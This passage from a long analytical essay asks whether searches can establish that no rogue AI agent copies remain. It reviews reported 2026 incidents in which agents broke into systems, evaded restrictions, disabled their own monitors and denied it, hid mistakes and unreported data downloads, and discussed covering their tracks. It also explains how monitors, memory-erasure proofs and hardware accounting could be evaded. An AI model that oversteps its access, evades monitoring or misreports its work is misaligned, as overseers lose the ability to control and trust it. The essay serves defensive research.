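A bigger limitation is that this was a sample of messages, so it favoured agents that posted a lot. An agent that wrote ten of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages had a 1.6% chance of appearing in the sample, and an agent that read the board but never posted could not appear at all.

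OpenAI had also selected most of the transcripts by searching for the same board from which the investigators drew the messages. Agents that communicated only elsewhere would therefore be missing from both the transcripts and the test. If there had been another 100 of them, the test could still have traced 99 messages out of 100, while the transcripts covered only about 91% of the agents. The investigators limit their estimate to the board. They did find other channels, which they judged to be a small minority of the communication, but they did so by scanning transcripts from the same set. (Agent activity on other websites came to light later.)

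The test also assumes that nobody deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. A deleted message cannot appear in a sample, so deletions would make coverage look better than it was. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, and thought the agents had little reason to delete any. But by 19 July, agents had obtained administrator access to the system that held the board, and the investigators had no transcripts from that later break-in. They considered significant changes to the board unlikely but could not rule them out.

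Even so, tracing was a useful test because it could fail, as it had with the first set. Without it, 285 long transcripts full of incriminating detail might easily have seemed sufficient.

### The gap between crude tests and complete erasure

Skilled tampering might leave nothing for investigators to find. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the crude tests they saw were far from tampering that erases all evidence of itself. If agents had attempted that kind of tampering, they argue, some attempts should have been more ambitious than the tests but still visible. They found none, and took this as evidence against large-scale tampering that they had missed.

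The argument assumes that agents improve gradually. In this incident they mostly did. They refined their methods in visible steps between 9 and 11 July and shared the results on the board, which left a trail of partial successes. They also apparently crashed some of their own machines.

A single capable agent working alone might not go through the intermediate stages, and an agent that started with a finished tool would not. New access can also let agents skip these stages, since an intruder who gains administrator rights may go from editing no records to editing all of them. OpenAI reported that agents broke into more of its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, after the period the investigators studied.

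The argument also requires that the search would have found any intermediate cases. This is its weakest point, because the search missed known examples of crude tampering. Suppose the investigators initially put the probability of large-scale tampering at 10%. If such tampering had an 80% chance of leaving intermediate cases, and the search had a 70% chance of finding them, finding none reduces the probability to 4.7%. If both chances were 95%, the probability would fall to about 1%.

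Some kinds of tampering would also destroy the intermediate evidence. The agents' working environments sometimes reset, which wiped recent parts of their transcripts, and some agents hoped to trigger a reset on purpose. If one had succeeded, the reset could have erased the record of how the agent did it. The investigators were relatively confident that no agent had succeeded by 13 July, because the board showed a long series of failures, but they could not rule out a later success.

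Accidental resets make deliberate deletion harder to notice. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, and most transcripts had small gaps. If records were normally complete, a gap would be a reason to investigate, though an unexpected absence of signals might be too.

### Whether the reasoning record stays informative

The agents wrote their own reasoning record and could presumably have made it misleading. At least one agent wondered whether its thoughts were being logged and seems to have concluded that they were. Yet the agents paid the record little attention, and because nobody knows why, it is hard to predict whether later models will do the same.

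OpenAI has greatly increased its scrutiny of its agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons about its task, and also watches their tools and actions more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) includes chain-of-thought monitoring in its plan of action and says that safeguards it already uses in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but these agents were not trying to evade those safeguards, so the safeguards might miss agents that are.

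Publishing the investigation could make the reasoning record less useful. The agents had already adapted to one paper about how a scorer might check them. A later model could learn from the METR and Redwood report, either online or in training, that investigators read the reasoning record, which was the only record earlier models had left unaltered.

Knowing this might not be enough to defeat the monitoring. If a model has to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, it could keep the plan out of the record only by making itself less likely to succeed. This protection would be weaker for simple actions that need little planning, and would disappear if models learned to do complicated planning without writing it down.

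Developers can also damage the channel themselves if they train a model to avoid whatever reasoning their monitors flag, because this may remove the revealing reasoning and leave the behaviour. That would be evolved evasion, like the spread of malaria parasites that the usual test cannot detect, and the model would not need to know about the monitoring. The investigators say OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Following that policy may protect the signal more than keeping the monitoring secret would.

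Evidence gathered before defenders reveal that they monitor reasoning still counts afterward. Suppose they monitor for 24 months with a 10% monthly chance of detecting a copy, then publish the fact that they are monitoring, which lowers the chance to 2% for the next 12 months. If they detect nothing in all 36 months, the residual probability is 5.9%, compared with 2.2% if the chance had stayed at 10%. Almost all of that evidence comes from the first 24 months, and it depends on the copy not having guessed earlier that someone was reading its reasoning.

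## Empty searches for rogue agent activity in 2026

A search can also fail when the target isn't hiding. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AI companies and independent researchers looked for other cases of AI agents acting without permission. Several searches missed incidents that came to light weeks or months later, sometimes because of ordinary gaps and sometimes in cases that involved some hiding.

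These agents ran on their developers' systems during training and tests, and the developers could shut them down. As far as anyone has established, none of the agents was a rogue AI copy. The developers also had transcripts, which nobody would have for a copy running elsewhere, so these searches were easier in that respect than a search for escaped copies would be.

### The transcripts that Anthropic's search left out

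After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether its model Claude had ever reached the internet from cybersecurity tests that should have been offline. On 30 July it reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems.

The review had missed a fourth incident, an attack on a real target in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had left the searching to AI because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the one that recorded this attack. Staff noticed the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

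Claude does not seem to have contributed to the search missing the incident. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the model in the overlooked incident had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abort the task. A fault in the test setup prevented that, and the model then broke into someone else's machine. If the overlooked set of runs was never among the 141,006 searched, as Anthropic's account suggests, reading those runs more carefully could not have revealed the incident.

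Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

The known incidents served as positive controls, but there were only four. A search that caught half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the search, and all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. They are therefore a poor guide to whether the search would find other kinds of incident.

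Using Claude as the reviewer may be another weakness. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model was causing no real harm, so a model that has misread its situation can mislead a monitor unintentionally.

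Anthropic found one sign that the model's behaviour depended on who was watching. When questioned after the incident, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. But its answers were inconsistent, and they have no bearing on the overlooked transcripts, which involved a different model. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

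### Three months on a public wiki

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and colleagues were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, which kinds of software an agent might be able to leave messages on. Its suggestions included early wikis, which are websites that visitors can edit.

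The search led to DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there. The agents appeared to be working on timed research tasks, and they used the site to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

They were conspicuous. About half chose names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and they made around 13,000 of the edits in a single week in June. A moderator had noticed the messages by 2 June but apparently took them for spam and cleaned them up. It was almost three months before anyone recognised what they were.

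The agents also discussed ways to evade detection and mask their behaviour. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning with Z. The backups kept the messages available to other agents but also left more evidence on a public site.

People also contributed to the delay. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published their findings on 4 September. Four people said some in the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation. Willison finds a cover-up hard to explain, since the evidence was already on public websites.

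The searches missed the agents partly because the agents were trying to hide, but mostly because people hadn't looked in the right place. The agents discussed evasion, but their messages stayed in public view under conspicuous names, and outsiders found the messages soon after thinking to check old wikis.

### More sites within hours

The wiki gave other searchers odd names and reused phrases to look for. Within a few hours of publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing more sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same names and phrases.

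In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. One had found at least 10 additional sites, another had found 18, and Von Arx's group had found 23. Reuters could not verify every site, and Axios notes that most finds were a handful of posts that nobody had traced to a particular company.

The new sites included a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had set up in 2008. They also showed that the agents had been active both before and after the dates the original report examined, as Slade Byrd told Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The first group had thousands of messages from the same agents to study, but it still missed activity on other sites and in other months.

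Matching names and phrases is fast, but it would miss an agent that used a new name and new wording on every site. Von Arx said of the undiscovered activity, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### Erased and inaccessible records

In late September, a team at Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations since March. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) used only public data, such as archived web requests and public reports from a website-scanning service. The team found that agents had reached test versions of several organisations' websites, where the data was public as far as the team knew. Agents had also probed a wider set of sites, including the Mayo Clinic's, and tried to open files that could contain non-public information. The team found no proof that those attempts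 had worked.

The lack of proof was less reassuring because some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. The team concluded that public information could not rule out access to sensitive data. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% suspicion that agents obtained such data. Finding no record lowers that suspicion to 2.4% if a successful attempt would leave a readable record 90% of the time, but only to 15% if it would leave one 30% of the time.

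These methods let agents get around limits on their web access, so the loss of records may have been a side effect. Majid and colleagues do not claim that the agents chose the methods to destroy evidence. Any miss would count as passive if the loss was a side effect, and as signal suppression if it was deliberate. The public evidence does not settle which. People had also removed evidence. An administrator had deleted the original of one wiki message that the team used, but a preserved copy survived.

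Organisations the agents visited may have logs that could answer some of these questions. In Australia, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to that portal, and that agents' activity on several other government sites involved public information.

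### OpenAI's continuing review

In July OpenAI said it had not identified any other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack (Quartz, 2026). The company told ITPro much the same in September, adding that its review was still under way. This claim could be true no matter how many smaller incidents OpenAI found.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, though TechSpot points out that a notice does not necessarily mean agents broke in or saw private data. The company expects to send more notices. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems filter the records before human investigators examine possible cases, so investigators may never see an incident the filter misses.

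Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company disclosed four more incidents in October and classed two of them as critical. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, which draws on Fortune's coverage, adds that all four took place in June and that OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September. In one critical case, a model downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not report this to its evaluators. In the other, a model took hospital data without authorisation, and the AI system grading its answers did not consistently flag this. Anyone who checked only the models' answers and grades could have missed both incidents.

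Some of OpenAI's disclosures involve clearer deception. During training, many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes from the user, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). They put these instructions in the summaries they used to continue long tasks.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from early October. One agent switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Another removed its own monitor and denied it to the programmer it was working for. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is developing tests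 of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

OpenAI published those two cases within about two weeks, compared with months for the incidents in June. On 18 November it disclosed another event from a few weeks earlier, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Detection may have become faster, but the known recent incidents would all have been found quickly either way, because an October incident that takes five months to find would still be unknown in November.

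The total number of incidents is also in dispute. OpenAI's public list had 19 in mid-October. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that during its internal investigation it had acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented, and the two figures may cover different things.

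### Why known misses understate concealment

Incomplete coverage was enough to make Anthropic's first search fail and to keep DseWiki out of the news for three months. Neither required skilled hiding. But these cases don't show that concealment is rare, because a miss becomes known only if someone later finds what the search overlooked.

Suppose searches miss ten incidents through ordinary gaps and another ten because agents hid them well. If later searches uncover 80% of the ordinary misses and 5% of the hidden ones, investigators will learn of about eight ordinary misses and probably at most one hidden incident. Hiding would then seem to explain few of the misses, although it explained half of them.

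A second search can show what the first one missed, especially if it uses a different method. Anthropic found transcripts it had overlooked while gathering files for an outside investigator, and Von Arx's group found DseWiki by asking where agents could leave messages. If two searches are independent, investigators can also use the overlap between their results to estimate how much both missed.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

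Ecologists use this idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. For websites, a site counts as marked if it is on the first searcher's list.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna finds 12 sites that agents have used and Ben, working separately, finds 15. Nine sites are on both lists. Ben has found nine of Anna's 12 sites, or 75%, which suggests that he finds about 75% of all sites. If his 15 sites are 75% of the total, there are 20 altogether. The general formula is

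**estimated total = (number Anna found × number Ben found) / number both found**

Together they have found 18 different sites, and an estimated two more exist that neither has found. This estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small. If there were 28 sites, including ten that neither had found, they would still have a 6% chance of finding at least nine in common.

The method assumes that Ben is as likely to find a site Anna missed as one she found. This assumption fails if some sites are harder for both of them to find. Suppose there are 200 sites, and each searcher independently finds 90% of the 100 easy ones and 10% of the 100 difficult ones. On average, each finds 100 sites, and they have 82 in common. The formula gives a total of about 122, which implies that only four sites were missed by both, when the actual number is 82.

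The estimate is too low because the overlap comes almost entirely from the easy sites. Ben's success in finding Anna's sites makes him look thorough, but her list contains few of the difficult sites he would be likely to miss. If neither could find any of the difficult sites, those sites would not affect the calculation.

The searches of September 2026 probably shared blind spots of this kind. Many investigators looked for text or usernames from DseWiki, so they would all tend to miss agents that wrote differently. Some also shared their finds, which increases the overlap between their lists without showing that anyone searched thoroughly. Satter and Seetharaman report that most investigators identified the same core set of sites, but they don't give the overlap between particular lists. The published counts are therefore not enough for even a rough calculation.

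Other errors push the estimate up. If Anna wrongly lists a site that agents never used, Ben is unlikely to list it, so the overlap becomes a smaller share of her list and the estimated total rises. The estimate also rises if Ben, looking for new sites, skips those Anna has already reported. Investigators would therefore need to confirm each site and record everything they found independently, including duplicates.

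Searchers can reduce their shared blind spots by using different kinds of evidence. One could match phrases while another looked for traffic from particular network addresses, as some investigators did when they traced activity to Microsoft infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses. The second search might still find an agent that had changed its wording. But an agent that knew about both methods could try to avoid both, and if it succeeded, the overlap between the two lists would not reveal it.

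## Evidence that does not need the target to reveal itself

If an agent avoids every search, the searchers have nothing to compare. But it still has to be stored somewhere, and to run, it needs chips and electricity. Defenders can use these requirements to rule out even a well-hidden copy. For example, if a machine's entire memory is full of other data, it has no room for a copy.

### Filling a device's whole memory

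*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a test, called a proof of secure erasure, for small devices such as wireless sensors. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, then requests it back. A device that returns all the data correctly must have stored all of it, which leaves no room for a hidden program.

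Suppose a device has 1,000 bytes of memory and a hidden program occupies eight of them. The verifier sends 1,000 random bytes. To keep the program, the device must store only 992 of them and guess the other eight. Its chance of guessing correctly is about one in 18 quintillion. Compressing the data doesn't help, because random data has no patterns to exploit. The device can pass only by letting the random data overwrite the program.

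Perito and Tsudik's test does not check whether a malicious program was there beforehand. If a device passes, the probability that it still contains one is practically zero, whether the initial probability was 10% or 90%. The verifier does not have to estimate a detection probability from past searches, and a program designed with full knowledge of the test has no advantage.

Returning all the data is slow, so in a quicker version the device replies with a short code calculated from the data. Perito and Tsudik use the last part of the data as the key for this calculation, so the device cannot start until that part arrives and has to store the rest until then. With an ordinary checksum, the device could calculate the code as the data arrived, without storing it. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the reply took another 28 to 95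 seconds, depending on the type of code.

They also considered checking only a random tenth of the memory. If hidden material filled 1% of the memory, their formula gives a 99.4% chance of detecting it (the paper prints 99.94%, apparently by mistake). But a program small enough to fit in a single 128-byte block would have about a 90% chance of going undetected.

### What the proof assumes

The verifier must know how much memory the device has. A device with an extra, undeclared disk could fill its declared memory with random data and keep a copy of its old contents on the disk. The proof also fails if someone has altered the hardware. The device needs a small read-only program that receives the data and sends the reply.

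The device must also have no outside help during the test, because a second machine could store the random data and supply the answers. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio. Some newer protocols use timing instead. The verifier asks a series of quick questions, and a distant machine cannot answer them fast enough.

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, compared seven protocols on three small devices and found that none was best in every setting. With the fastest software for each device, the protocols took between 1.3 and 31 seconds to erase 2 to 8 kilobytes. Three of the protocols resist outside help, and with 71 timed questions these three guarantee that the device has erased 90% of its memory, with a one in 1,000 chance of error.

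Whether 90% is enough depends on the size of what might be hidden. On a server with 15 terabytes of storage, the other 10% would be 1.5 terabytes, enough for three copies of the hypothetical 500-gigabyte model from earlier. To rule out even one copy, the guarantee would have to cover about 97% of the storage. Gil-Pons and colleagues say that reaching 99% would take hundreds of timed questions, which they consider inefficient.

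Proofs of space show that a computer has set aside a certain amount of storage, but using existing versions as an alternative way to prove erasure could leave a large part of the device's memory unerased. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains that these versions need considerably more memory than the amount they prove.

Even a perfect proof covers only one machine at one time. If a copy can move elsewhere before the test, it can return afterwards. The machine stays clean only if nobody reconnects it to a place where a copy has survived.

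### From sensors to AI servers

Engineers at Amodo Design, which works on AI verification, have tried to scale the method up to AI servers. According to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, sending random data to a full rack of servers with 500 terabytes of memory would take two to three hours, so the engineers have the servers generate the data themselves from a short key.

A server could now cheat by discarding the data and recalculating whatever the verifier asked for. To prevent that, each value depends on a long chain of earlier ones, and the verifier allows only about a millisecond for a reply. The processor they tested could do about 40,900 steps in that time, but recreating a value would take at least 65,536. A hidden processor twice as fast would have time to cheat, so the verifier has to know the machine's speed as well as its memory size.

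The engineers erased more than 1,900 megabytes of the two gigabytes of working memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with all of an attached disk. From tests on AI hardware, they estimate that filling the working memory of one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Filling 15 terabytes of disks as well could bring the total to more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes.

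All the memory has to be full at the same moment. If the engineers wiped one disk and then the next, data could move from the second to the first in between. Data could also move between connected servers, and network switches have memory too. So the whole data centre would have to stop work at the same time, or defenders would have to cut the links between its parts.

The software that runs the test has to take up a small amount of memory. samdorey expects to get this below about one gigabyte, far too little to hold a 500-gigabyte model. But 500 servers with a gigabyte each could hold the model in pieces, so a guarantee for each server doesn't automatically cover the whole building.

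### The nuclear material balance

Nuclear inspectors rely on a different physical limit, which is that plutonium and uranium do not vanish when someone steals them. For each plant and accounting period, they calculate

**opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

If nobody has lost or removed anything, the result should be zero, apart from measurement error. A thief might avoid every guard and camera, but the stolen plutonium will still be missing from the closing stock.

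The table gives invented figures for a plant that handles plutonium. The standard error is the typical size of a measurement error.

| Entry | Measured amount (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 | 1.5 |
| Receipts | 200 | 1.0 |
| Shipments | 180 | 1.0 |
| Closing stock | 517 | 1.5 |
| Unaccounted for | 3 | 2.5 |

Independent errors partly cancel out, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.5 kilograms. A gap of three kilograms could easily be measurement error. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they should investigate any gap above 4.2 kilograms. They would then have a 93% chance of noticing a theft of eight kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon, but only a 32% chance of noticing a theft of three kilograms.

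Large plants are harder to check. If a plant handled five times as much plutonium and the measurement errors grew in proportion, the chance of noticing an eight-kilogram theft would fall to 15%. But inspectors can measure these errors in advance by weighing known samples, which isn't possible with a missed rogue copy.

The accounts cover only what someone has entered in them. If a state builds a secret plant and supplies it from an undeclared mine, the accounts of its declared plants still balance.

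Accounting for AI models this way would be useless, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Defenders would have to account for hardware instead, since taking a chip leaves a gap in the stock and two people cannot both use all of a chip's capacity at once.

### Keeping accounts of AI chips

Proposals for international agreements on AI already include something like this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests first locating existing chips through declarations and inspections or by monitoring chip factories. Cameras or devices on the chips would then ensure that the chips stay there. Counting chips is easier than weighing plutonium, so the measurement error should be small.

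The opening stock is the least reliable figure in the accounts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

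New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and one makes almost all of the most advanced processors. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of an agreement.

That search gets harder as the hidden site gets smaller. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what is visible from outside a site when nobody is trying to conceal it. The sizes are based on chips like Nvidia's H100.

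| Chips | Power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning, on something as small as a 12-metre container |

In a test sample, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail.

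Running a copy takes much less computing power than the agreements are designed to control. They mainly concern training new models, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would exclude sites too small for large training runs. But a 500-gigabyte model can fit in the memory of eight 80-gigabyte chips, which would draw about eight kilowatts. A million unaccounted-for chips would make 125,000 such groups. To rule out a single running copy, the accounts would have to be correct to within eight chips in 20 million.

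### Whether monitoring could exclude a running copy

Inspectors who know where a chip is still have to find out what it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that one AI chip drew over 23.4 hours. A monitoring program learned the pattern of the declared work, which was answering prompts and sitting idle, and flagged anything that differed from it. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. It also detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

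A chip cannot train a model without drawing current, and the operator in this test could not touch the sensor. But the result also depends on recordings of the declared work, which an operator can corrupt. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every period of one hidden training run. It also raised no alarms on declared work. A positive control would not have revealed the fault, because the monitor still detected more than 99% of undisguised training.

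Kimpson's experiment was designed to find hidden training. A rogue copy might be much harder to find, because it would mostly be answering prompts, which is also what the operator has declared. Inspectors would have to distinguish one model's answers from another's by their electric current.

Traffic could be more revealing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes fitting a device to every data cable entering or leaving a data centre. The devices would record a short fingerprint of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and check it. A copy inside the data centre could still run, but anything it sent out through those cables would leave a record.

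Auditors could check only a sample of that traffic. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the online forum LessWrong, considers an operator whose 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day. Auditors could verify around 11,000 requests a day by using 100 of the chips for a slow but secure form of checking. If all of them passed, auditors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. That would be a strong result for a treaty on overall use, but 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly five million requests a day, which is more than enough for a rogue copy.

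The same draft suggests comparing the hardware's capacity with the work it visibly produced, which would be a material balance for computing time. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. A comparison accurate to 1% leaves 2,400 of those in doubt, and a copy running all day on eight chips uses only 192. On a single eight-chip server, the same 1% is about two chip-hours, so a copy using all eight chips could run unnoticed for only about 15 minutes a day. As with plutonium, the accounts are most useful when each covers a small unit.

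New hardware might identify the model directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can inspect the data going in and out. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory*, would put a small monitoring chip beneath the memory to certify what the memory contains. Inspectors could then compare the contents with a list of permitted models. This would probably be the most direct way to rule out a running copy, but it would work only on chips with the new parts. The LessWrong draft favors equipment that operators can add to existing machines, partly because new AI hardware takes years to arrive and nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip is free of tampering.

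None of these monitors would detect a copy that is merely stored, so inspectors have to account for storage too. The LessWrong draft suggests filling a machine's spare memory with random data and then testing that memory as in a proof of erasure.

To keep working, the machine needs useful data in the rest of its memory, and useful data can often be compressed. Perito and Tsudik note that attackers have beaten older tests by compressing legitimate software to make room for their own. Shrinking ten terabytes of declared files by 5% would free enough space for a 500-gigabyte model.

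### Replacing the hardware

Defenders could avoid the technical limits of erasure by throwing the machines away. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing the network and computing equipment would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat was gone, but he doubts that governments would do it short of a near-existential catastrophe.

His confidence seems justified for the machines that people actually replace. Someone who replaces a machine doesn't have to find the copy or trust anything the old machine reports. Unlike a proof of erasure, replacement also covers hardware that has been altered and memory that nobody can wipe.

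Companies and households would want their files restored from backups, which could reintroduce the threat if any backup contained a copy of it. If there were 10,000 backup archives, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of containing a copy, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. Defenders would have to inspect the backups or do without them. They would also have to keep the new equipment away from any old equipment still in use.

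Replacement is more plausible for one building than for the world. A company that suspected a copy in a single data centre could disconnect the building, wipe the machines over a day or two, and replace only the parts it could not wipe. That would cost far less than replacing everything and would give nearly as much confidence, as long as the copy had not already left.

### Relying on one copy in a hundred to slip

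Defenders who cannot reach every machine might hope that a large population of copies would reveal itself. The LessWrong draft similarly argues that a state trying to cheat secretly on an AI agreement "is caught if they fail to stay hidden even once", so defenders can add detection methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

For copies, the argument depends on whether they make mistakes independently. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each has a 2% chance of making a mistake that defenders notice during a search. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that defenders notice none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Starting from even odds that the copies exist, a search that turned up no mistakes would reduce the probability to 12%.

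If identical copies in identical situations all make the same decision, either all of them slip or none do. The chance of silence is then 98%, so silence hardly changes the odds. The table adds two cases in between, each with the same average slip rate of 2%.

| How the 100 copies behave | Chance of complete silence | Residual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13% | 12% |
| Independently, but with a 50% chance that this model never slips and a 50% chance that each copy slips at a rate of 4% | 51% | 34% |
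| In five groups of 20, with each group acting as one | 90% | 47% |
| All alike | 98% | 49% |

In the second row, the copies make separate mistakes, but defenders don't know how careful the model is. Silence makes it more likely that the model is one that never slips. An average slip rate is therefore not enough for the calculation, even an accurate one measured across many models.

Copies that have the same information are likely to make the same errors of judgement, such as wrongly believing that nobody reads a certain log. Accidents in the surroundings, such as a full disk or a curious technician, vary more from one machine to another, so defenders can count on 100 separate chances only for such accidents. The LessWrong draft adds that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a duplicate of the defences, which would remove many of the errors that all copies share.

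The population can also limit its risk of detection by staying small. If five copies each have an independent 2% chance of slipping, there is a 90% chance that none will. A small dormant population is more likely to die out as disks fail and accounts close, but that could take years.

### Machines missing from the inventory

Erasure, hardware accounting and replacement do not rely on a copy making a mistake. Defenders can use them to show that a known set of machines contains no copy, provided that they control those machines and their connections. This is probably achievable for a single disconnected data centre, but extending it to every machine in the world is difficult because defenders would need a complete list of them.

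Wiping 99% of the places where a copy might be is no evidence that the copy is gone if it knew which places would be wiped and had time to move to the other 1%. A search that follows a published plan has the same problem.

Defenders therefore have to cut a building's connections before they start wiping, and even that may be too late, because the 500-gigabyte model could copy itself elsewhere in little more than an hour. Certifying the building would require records showing that no such transfer took place, and a copy of the model with access to those records might have altered them.

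Inspectors can improve the list in some places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's design, so that nobody can build a data centre with a hidden room. Inspections and satellite images could help find entire undeclared sites. The LessWrong draft does not cover undeclared data centres. It calls them a "very important, upstream problem" and suggests that the solutions are more political than technical.

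Most of these efforts concern specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and a stored copy doesn't need a processor at all. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its model across many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program to reassemble it once the news suggests that containment is ending. Inspectors could count every AI chip and still miss this system, because the pieces would be on ordinary disks and phones that no proposed inventory covers.

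## Whether silence can be evidence of hiding

No inventory will cover every disk and phone, so defenders may search for years, find nothing, and still know of places where a copy could be. They would be wrong to treat finding nothing as proof that no copies remain. They would also be wrong to treat it as a sign of how well the copies hide, which would make the copies seem more dangerous with each quiet month. Officials made this second mistake in California in 1942 and about Iraq before the 2003 war.

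### The likelihood ratio

An observation supports one explanation over another if it is more probable under the first. For silence, the comparison is

**P(silence | hidden) / P(silence | absent)**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding nothing if a threat is present and hiding, divided by the probability of finding nothing if there is no threat. Multiplying the odds that a threat is present before the search by this ratio gives the odds after a search that finds nothing.

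If an absent threat always produces silence, a present threat cannot make silence more likely. Silence can therefore lower the probability that a threat is present or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it. A perfect hider is also always silent, so the ratio of the probability of silence with the threat present to that with it absent is exactly 1, and silence leaves the probability of a threat unchanged.

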